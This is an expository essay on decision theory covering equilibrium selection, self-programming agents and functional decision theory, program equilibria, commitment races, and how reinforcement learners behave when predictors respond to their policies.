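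Golman and Page constructed a family of games, one of which has the payoffs below. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **Play 2** | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| **Play 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone playing action 1 is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone playing action 2. If a third of the population starts with each action, action 1 earns about −3 on average, action 2 about −331, and action 3 earns 0.

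Under the best response dynamic, people switch to action 3, and the shares playing actions 1 and 2 shrink together. Once fewer than 0.2% of the population play action 1, the large loss from meeting them hardly ever occurs, and action 2 becomes the best response. Everyone ends up playing action 2 and earning a payoff of 2.

Under the replicator dynamic, people copy those who are doing better, and action 2 does so badly that it nearly vanishes at once. That leaves actions 1 and 3 with about half the population each. Action 1 now earns about 0.45, because almost nobody plays action 2 against it, so it spreads until everyone plays it and earns 1.

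By making the payoffs more extreme, Golman and Page could make the two rules lead to different equilibria from as large a fraction of starting points as they liked. Their payoffs are contrived, though, and in a three-action game that other economists had used in experiments, the rules lead to different equilibria from only a small fraction of starting points. Persistent small mistakes often single out one equilibrium in the very long run, but they aren't a neutral way of choosing either. Golman and Page note that in games with three actions, the equilibrium selected can also depend on the learning rule.

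An equilibrium theorist can treat all of this as history, as she did with the rule of the road. A population that arrived at 2 is better off than one that arrived at 1, but no more rational. Which learning rule people use may also depend on what they happen to know, since best responders must know the payoff of every action, while imitators need to know only the payoffs of the people they meet.

This is convincing for a population that has settled, but a newcomer to the mixed population has to act before it settles. Suppose she must choose one action permanently and cares only about the long run. If the others are best responders, she should choose action 2, because action 1 would eventually give her 10 less per round. If they are imitators, she should choose action 1, because action 2 would give her 998 less. The payoffs and the list of equilibria are the same in both cases, so what she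 should do depends on how the others learn.

The theorist can still include the process in the newcomer's beliefs about the world, as she did with the driver's knowledge of traffic. The newcomer then follows the norm of responding as well as she can to what she expects, and its recommendation is correct whether or not the population ever reaches an equilibrium. To get a recommendation from equilibrium itself, the theorist would have to say which of the two equilibria is the rational one, and like Harsanyi and Selten, she would need more than the definition of equilibrium to do so.

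## Whether a rational agent would program itself to follow functional decision theory

A newcomer who must pick one action permanently is choosing for all her later selves. An agent that can reprogram itself makes the same sort of choice about every decision it will face. Defenders of functional decision theory have argued that a rational agent of this kind would program itself to follow that theory.

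Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, made an early version of this claim about a forerunner of FDT. He wrote that a follower of EDT or CDT, given the option, would imitate a timeless decision-maker "on a large class of problems". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. An agent expects to face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has not yet examined her. She can see that committed one-boxers will average $900,000 and committed two-boxers $101,000.
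2. If she can commit herself now, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend committing to one box.
3. The hitchhiker, before he meets the driver, and a player who is about to be copied can reason in the same way.
4. Nobody can foresee every problem of this kind, so a general rule is better than a list of commitments.
5. FDT is that general rule.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory (FDT): "FDT agents simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act." An ideal agent would therefore run FDT.

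Opponents of FDT accept much of this. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. The problem with the last step is that the reasons for committing all concern future predictions, but FDT also recommends taking one box when the prediction has already been made.

### An early predictor and a late one

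Suppose a follower of CDT can rewrite her decision rule on day 0. An early predictor scanned her on day −1, and a late predictor will scan her on day 1. On day 2 each offers her a Newcomb problem with the usual sums. Each predicts what she will do on day 2, taking any rewrite of her rule into account, and is right nine times out of ten.

On day 0 she compares rules by their causal consequences. Her new rule can't affect the early predictor's scan, so she gives the early million the same probability, *q*, whichever rule she adopts. But the late predictor will examine the rule she adopts.

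| Rule adopted on day 0 | Value against the early predictor | Value against the late predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **One box from both** | $1,000,000 × *q* | $900,000 |
| **Two boxes from both** | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 | $101,000 |
| **Two boxes from the early, one from the late** | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 | $900,000 |

The mixed rule is the best by her present standard. It is worth $799,000 more than always taking two boxes, and $1,000 more than taking one box from each predictor, which FDT recommends if both predictors modelled her decision function. So a follower of CDT who can program herself gives up CDT but doesn't replace it with FDT. Defenders of FDT call the rule she adopts "son-of-CDT".

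*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes the early half of the example in a different setting. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, an agent who follows CDT will take both boxes even if she can bind herself to any plan, because none of her plans can affect the forecast.

Her choices also depend on when she can rewrite herself. She would have taken only one box from each predictor if she could have done so on day −2, and she will take two boxes from each if her chance comes only on day 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent who rewrites herself on day 0 will cooperate with copies made of her afterwards, since her new rule causes theirs. She will defect against a copy made on day −1. That copy can reason to the same new rule, and then both defect and get 1 each.

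A follower of EDT chooses differently. If she hasn't seen inside the early predictor's box, adopting a rule that takes one box from him is evidence that it contains the million, so she programs herself to take one box from both predictors, as FDT recommends. But if she saw the million in the early predictor's box before day 0, her choice of rule is no longer evidence about what it contains, and she programs herself to take both boxes from him. The rule an agent adopts therefore depends on the theory she starts with, the day she gets the chance to program herself and what she has already seen.

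A defender of FDT can point out that a CDT follower will probably get only $1,000 from the early predictor, since an accurate predictor would have foreseen the rewriting. She would have been richer if she had followed FDT all along. But on day 0, she has no way to act on that under CDT.

### Rules that endorse themselves

Defenders of FDT can answer that the example counts against CDT, not FDT. A follower of CDT wants to replace her rule as soon as she can, but they say a follower of FDT never does. It would be odd for the correct theory of choice to advise people to stop following it.

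Skyrms raised this issue in 1982, and Meacham makes it precise. A policy specifies what an agent does in every decision problem it might face. Given certain beliefs and desires, a decision rule is *self-recommending* if the policy its followers carry out is among those the rule ranks highest. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their desires or break the rule, because they could have reason to restrict their own future choices under any theory.

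Even then, EDT and CDT both fail. EDT recommends taking both of the transparent boxes, so agents who follow it usually find one of them empty. An agent who used EDT before seeing the boxes would prefer a policy of taking only one box, whatever she sees.

For CDT, Meacham uses a case without a predictor. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces within two minutes, first half of it, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10. Accepting any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, since one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she follows CDT, accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10, or −9. By CDT's own measure, a policy of accepting only the first hundred pieces would have been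 worth almost 1.

A decision rule is self-recommending if an agent who follows it would choose to install that same rule. This is an equilibrium condition. The rule is a fixed point of the operation that replaces a rule with the one its follower would install, and as in a Nash equilibrium, the agent has no reason to switch.

Self-recommendation also has the same weakness as Nash equilibrium, because too many rules satisfy it. Suppose the follower of CDT adopts the rule "do whatever belonged to the policy with the highest causal expected value on day 0". If she gets another chance to rewrite herself on day 3, she will judge the candidates by their expected value on day 0 and keep the policy she already has. The same is true for any other day, or for evidential expected value. Even a silly rule can recommend itself. An agent whose rule was to take the first option on any list would keep that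 rule if "no change" came first. So a defender of FDT may reasonably expect a good theory to recommend itself, but this condition can't single out FDT. To arrive at one rule, somebody has to specify where the agent starts, as with the driving game and the bargaining problem.

FDT may not always satisfy the condition either. Schwarz's referee report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes someone who gives bad options to agents because they use FDT. An agent who foresaw this and could change her decision rule would have good reason to do so. Defenders of FDT call such a case unfair, and most of their opponents agree that it proves little, since one can imagine someone who punishes the followers of any theory.

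Schwarz therefore constructed Newcomb's Revenge, a case that is harder to dismiss. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but the demon has forecast what the chooser *would* do in that problem and put the million in the opaque box only if she would take two boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. If the forecasts are perfect, people who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would take two leave with $1,001,000. Like Newcomb's predictor, the demon responds to what people would choose, whatever their theory.

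Suppose an agent will face exactly one of the two problems, with perfect forecasts in both. A disposition to take one box gains her $999,000 in the original problem and costs her $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so she should expect to gain from it only if the probability of facing the original is above about 50.03%. A follower of FDT could take this into account, because the demon's forecast in the Revenge also depends on her decision function, but then even her choice in Newcomb's problem depends on which demons she expects to meet. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right, and it means the case for one-boxing depends on which problems agents actually tend to face.

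### A standpoint before every prediction

The other reply to the two-predictor example is that day 0 is the wrong day to judge from. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski, the defender who had read MacAskill's draft, explained how he understands the claim that such theories get the most utility, using updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT. Followers of UDT judge their policies by the prior probabilities that define the decision problem. Judged from before day −1, the best policy is to take one box from both predictors.

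MacAskill had objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. Someone expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but she has now tasted both and likes hummus better. He argued that if her choice is judged by her prior, the expectation she had before tasting them, she should order avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what she learns. Judged by her prior, "order whichever I turn out to like" does better than "order avocado", so she orders hummus. Judging by the prior and judging by current information lead to different acts only when someone else's behaviour depends on what she would do in situations she isn't in. Demski's reply answers the sandwich objection, but it doesn't establish which prior she should use.

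Meacham had proposed a similar theory, which he called cohesive decision theory. Greene restates it. The agent should act on the policy *s* with the highest value of

∑ *c*₀(*w* : *s*) *u*(*w*), summed over possible worlds *w*,

where *u*(*w*) is the utility of a world and *c*₀ stands for her initial credences, the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. The colon leaves open whether policies and worlds have an evidential or a causal connection.

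Greene finds a problem with each reading. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. On the evidential reading, the theory can advise people not to smoke, so they give up a pleasure without preventing any cancer. On the causal reading, the policy of taking one box helps only if the prediction hasn't happened yet. An agent with no evidence doesn't know what day it is, so she has to assign a probability to being located before the prediction. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual payoffs, one-boxing is best if that probability is above 0.1%. But it is hard to see how anyone could assign it, and it would change if the prediction were made earlier.

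Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this problem, because the agent asks what depends on her function's output, and the date is irrelevant to that question. That is an advantage over the causal version of Meacham's theory, but it relies on an account of impossible suppositions, which FDT still lacks. Elsewhere, Demski acknowledges another drawback, which is that UDT needs more information than EDT or CDT do, because a decision problem doesn't supply the agent with a prior. It is unclear which prior is right for a real agent, or even which mathematical truths she should take for granted from the standpoint of that prior.

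This reply also does not fit the argument it is supposed to save, which predicts what a rational agent would program herself to do. An agent using CDT on day 0 would not choose to evaluate her options from before day −1, so telling her to do so is a claim about how she ought to judge. It may be good advice, but it needs a defence of its own, which the self-programming argument was meant to provide.

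### The best rule to have and the rational act

Many philosophers accept that an agent can benefit from following a rule like FDT, but deny that this makes the resulting acts rational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used a story from Thomas Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer affect him. Parfit held that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational in this way, but that what he does under the drug's influence is still irrational.

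David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In Greene's version, an agent should carry out a plan now if following it was best at some earlier time. But Gauthier didn't specify which earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the plan to take one box is best before the prediction is made and worse afterward.

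In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, the relevant time is when the agent actually resolved on the plan. This doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor after the forecast has been made, since she never had an occasion to resolve on anything. Gauthier later retreated to the view that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, because paying $1,000 is better than having died in the desert. Carrying out a threat that has failed doesn't pass, because it leaves the agent worse off than if he had never made the threat.

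Greene sides with the earlier Gauthier and compares decision theorists to scientists testing medicines, who have to decide what to vary. If an experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking two boxes always brings $1,000 more. If she varies the theory people follow and lets accurate predictors respond to it, those who take one box end up richer. On this account, the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about what to vary, and people who care about causes can still favour one box. Greene thinks we should vary the theory, because it would be strange if being rational put people at a disadvantage once we had removed differences in belief, ability and luck.

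Greene's causal experiment also needs a starting point, which is when an agent can first adopt a decision theory. Greene says that if a prediction precedes the agent's birth, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's theory. With the two predictors, an experiment that starts on day 0 favours the mixed rule, and one that starts before day −1 favours taking one box from both.

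MacAskill's best-known case vividly illustrates a drawback of the policy view. An agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she expected him to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she expected him to take Right. He is the last person in the universe, so his choice will never influence anyone else.

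FDT recommends Left. People who would take Left die with probability 10⁻²⁴, while people who would take Right always lose $100, so the policy of taking Left is better unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposes the principle that someone who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the option with the best outcome. FDT violates this principle because it recommends Left even though the chooser can see the bomb in Left.

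Demski replied that the problem already gives the bomb a tiny probability, and that we should judge agents by how they fare under the process that puts them in front of the boxes. Another commenter pointed out that the problem doesn't specify what the simulated chooser sees. If he sees no bomb, the best policy is "take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't", so FDT recommends Right to the man who is looking at a bomb. The conflict remains only if the predictor simulated him seeing a bomb. In that version, Demski's reply explains why someone would want to be disposed in advance to take Left, but it gives little reason to do so to a man who has only one life and knows that taking Left will kill him.

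MacAskill proposes to evaluate acts and rules separately, each by its own effects. One can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He adds that if the question is which procedure an agent should run, the answer won't look like FDT, EDT or CDT, because no brain could do the calculations in time and the best mixture of shortcuts will depend on the world the agent lives in.

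*On Functional Decision Theory* also points out that an engineer who wants an agent to prosper among blackmailers and copies can change what it cares about instead of its decision theory. A follower of CDT who is too proud to pay is a poor target for blackmail. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who values the other's payoff as much as her own gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting if the other cooperates. If the other defects, she gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so cooperation is her best response either way. Changing the agent's values doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

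Schwarz also argues that FDT can make its followers worse off. In his example, a man is sure that having a child would make him miserable, though he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have a child, and he is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless and does better. One reader objected that if every ancestor followed FDT and each had to be miserable to continue the line, the story couldn't have started. Schwarz replied that he had not assumed a perfect match between father and son.

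### Which point in the history to evaluate

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has proposed classifying these theories by the point or points in the causal history of a choice where the agent imagines a change and compares the results. The point is the act in CDT, the decision function's output in FDT, and an earlier plan or the agent's character in other theories. Easwaran doesn't privilege any one of these points. Several may be relevant to rationality, and they can conflict.

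For example, if we imagine changing only what the agent does on day 2, she should take two boxes from both predictors. If we imagine changing her rule on day 0, she should take two boxes from the early predictor and one from the late predictor. If we imagine changing whatever made her the agent she was before day −1, she should take one box from both. On Easwaran's view, all three comparisons can be correct, and there may be no further fact about which is *the* rational one.

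This explains much of the stalemate, since each side can show that its theory does best by its own comparison. The drawback is that an agent facing the boxes wants a single answer and may not get one.

In 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether the questions can be separated. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from the newsletter Bentham's Bulldog posted on LessWrong on 29 June, distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational acts, as Parfit did. It accuses defenders of FDT of assuming without argument that the distinction is empty. In one of its examples, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those it predicts would cut off a leg for no benefit thirty years later. Under FDT, a person who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg.

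Some readers answered that the essay's argument succeeds by definition, since it simply declares that decision theory isn't about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. In another exchange, a defender of FDT imagined an employer who won't hire a follower of CDT because he would steal from the house. The reply was that the example lets the applicant decide to follow FDT before the employer makes up her mind, but gives him no other way to bind himself. This is a good point against the self-programming argument in general. If the applicant can adopt FDT beforehand, he can bind himself, and CDT recommends that he do so, while an applicant who can't bind himself can't program himself to follow FDT either.

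The Bentham's Bulldog essay is less convincing when it claims that followers of EDT end up better off in the smoking case because they are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. As Greene explains, whether people have the lesion doesn't depend on their decision theory. If a whole population converted to EDT, just as many people would have lesions, and everyone would miss out on smoking.

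Demski has argued against treating acts and policies as separate questions. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes an agent's entire decision procedure and returns an outcome. The outcome can depend on what the procedure would do in various situations, including some that never happen. One can then check whether the beliefs the problem assigns to an agent match what happens when that agent faces it. The transparent boxes problem passes this check for any procedure. The smoking case fails it for CDT, because if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion. Demski thinks it is unfair to fault a theory for how it performs on a problem its followers could never face.

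He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set her decisions against each other. Taking both transparent boxes defeats the purpose she had before she saw them.

However, the conclusion follows partly from the definition. If a problem takes the whole procedure as its input, every prediction depends on the procedure, so the comparison starts before any prediction is made. Demski notes that beliefs can be required to match outcomes in more than one way. One version favours policies judged by the prior, and another favours agents who act on what they have learned. He prefers the first because it covers more cases, but says he could come to think the two equally general.

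### Agents who program themselves around each other

In the cases so far, only one agent could reprogram itself, and the predictors stayed fixed. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which every player chooses a program. Each player submits a program to play a one-off game for her, and each program can read the text of the others before it acts. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

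Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise defect." Both cooperate and get 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when the players choose programs, although it isn't one when they choose acts. The players don't need FDT for this. A follower of CDT who expects the other player to submit this program will submit it too, because her program's text causes the other program to cooperate.

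Comparing texts is fragile, since two programs that differ by a comma will defect against each other. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defect. Two such programs cooperate with each other rather than waiting for each other forever, even if different people wrote them in different styles. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. So if the statement "both cooperate" is provable, it is true, and the programs can prove this conditional themselves. By Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, a system that can prove such a conditional can also prove the statement, so each program finds the proof it needs to cooperate.

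Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give the players any combination of average payoffs possible in the game, provided that each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself against hostile opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. For example, Row might always cooperate while Column cooperates half the time, which gives Row 1.5 and Column 4. Programs that do this with each other and defect against any other program are in equilibrium, as are programs that reverse the roles. Letting players program themselves therefore makes the problem of choosing among equilibria much larger.

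The outcome can depend on who commits first. Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates with probability 0.4 if the other program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. Row reads it before writing hers. If she submits a program that always cooperates, she averages 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. Any other program gets her at most 1. So if she follows CDT, she submits the program that always cooperates, and Column averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.2. If Row had gone first with Column's program, she would have averaged 4.2 instead. If both submit that program without seeing the other's, both programs defect, because neither always cooperates, and each player gets 1.

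Row might do better if she were known to reject such demands. Rejecting this one lowers her payoff by only 0.2. If Column foresees that she will reject it, he gains nothing by making it, and he may offer equal cooperation instead, which gives her 3. But Column has an equally good reason to make his demand before finding out what she is like, so that her stubbornness can't influence him. Each player wants the other to have to take their rule as given, so both have an incentive to commit early, before they have thought much about the situation. Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in 2019.

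FDT doesn't remove the problem. Whether Row should give in depends on whether Column wrote his program in response to a prediction of her, and Column's best program depends on whether Row chose her rule in response to a prediction of him. If each is modelling the other, the order of submission no longer determines who is responding to whom. Neither player can use FDT's formula until its graph includes that information, and the two may draw the graph differently. If each draws it so that the other's program depends on their own, they can both hold out and get 1.

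## What learning agents do when their behaviour is predicted

An agent must know what depends on its decision function to use FDT's formula, but a learning agent can choose without this information. It tries its options, records the payoffs and repeats the options with high payoffs, so it might come to take one box simply because one-boxing has earned it a lot of money. This raises the question of whether agents that learn from experience end up doing what FDT recommends.

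### Learners that score actions

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied how programs that learn from rewards behave when others predict what they will do. Their first example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving will probably have the better record. But once people know that cars of this type always drive carefully, some will cut them off, as drivers have reportedly done to real self-driving cars. This drawback didn't show up in the daily record because the car was varying its acts, while other drivers respond to its policy.

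In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy, which here is its probability *p* of taking one box, but he can't foresee what it will do on a particular occasion. He fills the opaque box with probability *p*. Taking one box then pays 10*p* on average and taking both pays 5 + 10*p*, so the policy as a whole earns

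*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*.

This rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for an agent that always takes one box. FDT recommends always taking one box, because the prediction depends on the function that sets *p*.

The learners in the study estimate each action's average reward and usually choose the action with the highest estimate, occasionally trying the others. If a learner takes one box 95% of the time, one-boxing averages 9.5 and two-boxing 14.5, so the learner comes to rate two-boxing higher. If it takes both boxes 95% of the time, the averages are 0.5 and 5.5, and two-boxing still looks better. The difference is always 5 because the predictor acts on the same probability *p* whichever action the learner takes.

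Bell and colleagues proved a general theorem about such learners. Suppose a learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and it eventually chooses only actions with the highest estimates. Then the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is at least as good as any alternative, given the policy. Otherwise a better action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would switch to it. In this version of Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner can't settle on any other policy.

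The theorem also applies when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. These learners can therefore settle only on defection in the prisoner's dilemma, even against a copy of themselves.

They can lose much more than this. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability *p*. The first action pays 1 − 100(*p* − ½)² on average, and the second always pays 1 less. The best policy has *p* = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But the first action is better at every *p*, so the learner can settle only on always taking it, which earns −24.

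A learner that stops experimenting can avoid this result. Its estimates may stay wrong for actions it no longer takes, so it can settle on any single action, including one-boxing. If it settles on one-boxing, it earns 10 in every round because it never finds out how much taking both boxes would have paid.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if the payoffs change continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach one. Bell and colleagues tested this with the unequal version of Death in Damascus, in which the man has an even chance of surviving if Death visits him in Aleppo. Death now knows the learner's policy but can't foresee its choice on a given day. Going to Aleppo with probability *p* earns 20*p* − 15*p*² on average, which is highest at *p* = 2/3, the deliberational equilibrium found earlier. This policy is also the only ratifiable one, so learning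 could in principle lead to the act that FDT recommends.

A learner that nearly always takes whichever action looks best can't settle on this mixture. A softmax learner can, because it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(estimate/temperature). At high temperatures, it mixes almost evenly between actions whose estimates are nearly equal. As the temperature falls, it responds more sharply to small differences. Bell and colleagues set the temperature to 1/*n*^*α* after *n* rounds and ran at least 20,000 simulations for each *α* they tried. They counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. That estimate would be 6⅔ at the best mixture and 5 for a learner that always went to Aleppo. The learner reliably succeeded when the temperature fell slowly enough.

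Slow cooling doesn't always lead to convergence. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them evenly, and proved that softmax learners almost surely never converge. When a learner's policy is near the even mixture, its updates tend to move it further away.

Simulations of rock-paper-scissors show that failing to converge can be an advantage. The opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Only the even mixture of the three moves is ratifiable, and it earns an average of −3 a round. This is the worst policy available, because wins and losses are equally likely under any policy and the even mixture makes both as frequent as possible. FDT would recommend always playing the same move, such as rock, because every round would then be a draw and earn 0.

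In five simulations, a learner that experimented 1% of the time kept switching between moves, repeating each for longer and longer stretches, as in Shapley's game. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its choice frequencies never settle. When it is mostly repeating one move, it loses only about 0.09 per round.

The learner in Newcomb's problem can also do better by not settling. Suppose it experiments in 1% of rounds, estimates each option's value by averaging all its past payoffs, and has so far taken one box and earned about 9.9 a round. When it first tries both boxes, it will almost certainly get 15. It then switches to two-boxing, and the predictor responds to the new policy by usually leaving the opaque box empty. Two more rounds at 5 each bring the average for two-boxing down to 8.33, so the learner returns to one-boxing. Later experiments set off similar short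 spells of two-boxing. In the long run the learner takes one box about 98% of the time and still earns about 9.9 a round.

A learner that starts by taking both boxes continues to take both, because it gets 5 that way and usually gets nothing when it tries a single box. The theorem allows both outcomes, because the policy in the first case never converges. Bell and colleagues also proved that, as experimenting dies out, two actions can both keep a lasting share of the rounds only if always taking one earns as much as always taking the other. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so one of them must take over if the frequencies converge, but it could be either. Theorems about where policies converge are therefore not enough to predict how learners behave or how much they earn.

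### Learners that score policies

A learner can avoid these difficulties by scoring policies instead of actions. Suppose it follows one policy for 100 rounds, records the average payoff and then tries another. With *p* set to 0, 0.5 and 1, the averages are about 5, 7.5 and 10, so it learns to take one box.

Earlier work had studied learning of this kind. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) considered a population whose members either take their own predictability into account and take one box, or ignore it and take two. Predictors can observe each member's type. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) argued that a learner that repeats what has worked well follows EDT. As Bell and colleagues explain, learners that score policies usually converge in this work to the policy with the highest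 evidential expected value.

Many learning programs instead adjust their policies gradually, using a method called policy gradient. Bell and colleagues left this method for future work, but its behaviour in their Newcomb problem is easy to calculate. Let *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), where *θ* is the number the program adjusts to raise its average payoff. Since d*p*/d*θ* = *p*(1 − *p*), the true slope of the average payoff 5 + 5*p* with respect to *θ* is 5*p*(1 − *p*). This is positive, so the program should raise *p*.

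The standard estimate of the slope multiplies the payoff of each action the program takes by the derivative of the logarithm of that action's probability. On average this gives

*p*(1 − *p*) × [10*p* − (5 + 10*p*)] = −5*p*(1 − *p*).

This estimate has the right size but the wrong sign, so the program learns to take both boxes. It treats the payoff of each action as fixed, but both payoffs rise as *p* rises because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. Including this effect adds 10*p*(1 − *p*) and gives the correct slope. A program could also estimate the slope correctly by running two slightly different policies and comparing their average payoffs. To learn one-boxing, the program therefore has to measure how the predictor responds to its policy, as well as adjust the policy.

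The answer changes if the predictor can foresee the action itself. Suppose he is right with probability *a*, whichever action the learner takes. Taking one box then pays 10*a* on average and taking both pays 15 − 10*a*, so taking one box is better if *a* is above 3/4. In that case, the learner that scores actions learns to take one box, as does the program that uses the standard slope estimate. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor of this kind. They prefer one who knows only the policy, because someone with access to a program's code may be able to work out its probabilities but not predict its random draws.

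In all these cases, the learner compares the average payoffs that followed the options it scored, which is why Oesterheld connects such learning with EDT. If the predictor knows only the policy, the action gives no further evidence about the opaque box once the policy is fixed. This resembles the metatickle defence, in which self-knowledge removes the correlation between choice and prediction. If the learner scores policies, or the predictor foresees actions, the correlation remains and the learner takes one box.

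One-boxing by these learners agrees with FDT but isn't evidence for it over other theories that evaluate policies. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the 10 only if the learner's policy is to leave the 5 behind when it sees the 10. A learner that scores actions separately in each situation finds that taking both full boxes yields 15 instead of 10, so it learns to take both and rarely sees the 10 again. A learner that scores whole policies also counts the rounds in which the 10 is missing, and learns to leave the 5 behind. Updateless versions of EDT and CDT also recommend leaving the 5, as FDT does.

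Playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy could distinguish FDT from updateless CDT, but the result depends on how the learner experiments. If the copy always adopts the learner's current policy, cooperating with probability *p* gives an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = 1, so the learner learns to cooperate. If the two copies experiment separately, changing one's policy leaves the other's unchanged, and each learns that defection gives a higher payoff. MacDermott and colleagues raised this difficulty about learning such dependence between policies by experiment.

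The source of the rewards matters too. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. If the overseer in Newcomb's problem scores the agent by the money it actually gets, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. But suppose she sees only which boxes it takes and scores it by her estimate of its winnings. With the usual payoffs and a reliable predictor, an overseer who uses EDT would score one-boxing higher. Even a CDT agent would then take one box, because its act causes the score. An overseer who uses CDT would score two-boxing 1,000 higher, so even an EDT agent would take both boxes. Oesterheld did not model how the agent learns, but the example shows that an agent's behaviour may reflect the decision theory of whoever rewards it.

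### Populations in which like meets like

Policies can also spread through a population even if no individual learns to evaluate them. Under the replicator dynamic, cooperation dies out in the prisoner's dilemma if players meet at random. In 1994 Skyrms examined what happens when players are more likely to meet their own type.

Suppose that each player meets someone of her own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a fraction *x* of the population cooperate, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, while a defector meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. With the payoffs from the first section, their average earnings are

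- cooperators: 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*x*
- defectors: 1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*

The cooperators' advantage is therefore 3*r* − 1 − (1 − *r*)*x*. It falls from 3*r* − 1 when they are very rare to 4*r* − 2 when nearly everyone cooperates. If *r* is above 1/2, the advantage is always positive and cooperation takes over from any mixed starting population. If *r* is below 1/3, it is always negative and cooperation dies out. Between these values, the population approaches a stable mixture where the share of cooperators is (3*r* − 1)/(1 − *r*), which is one third when *r* = 0.4.

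These averages weight each payoff by the probability of meeting a cooperator *given* one's own strategy, as EDT does. A follower of EDT who knew only *r* and *x* would therefore choose whichever strategy was spreading. The calculation is the same whatever makes players tend to meet their own type, such as living near relatives or choosing partners by reputation.

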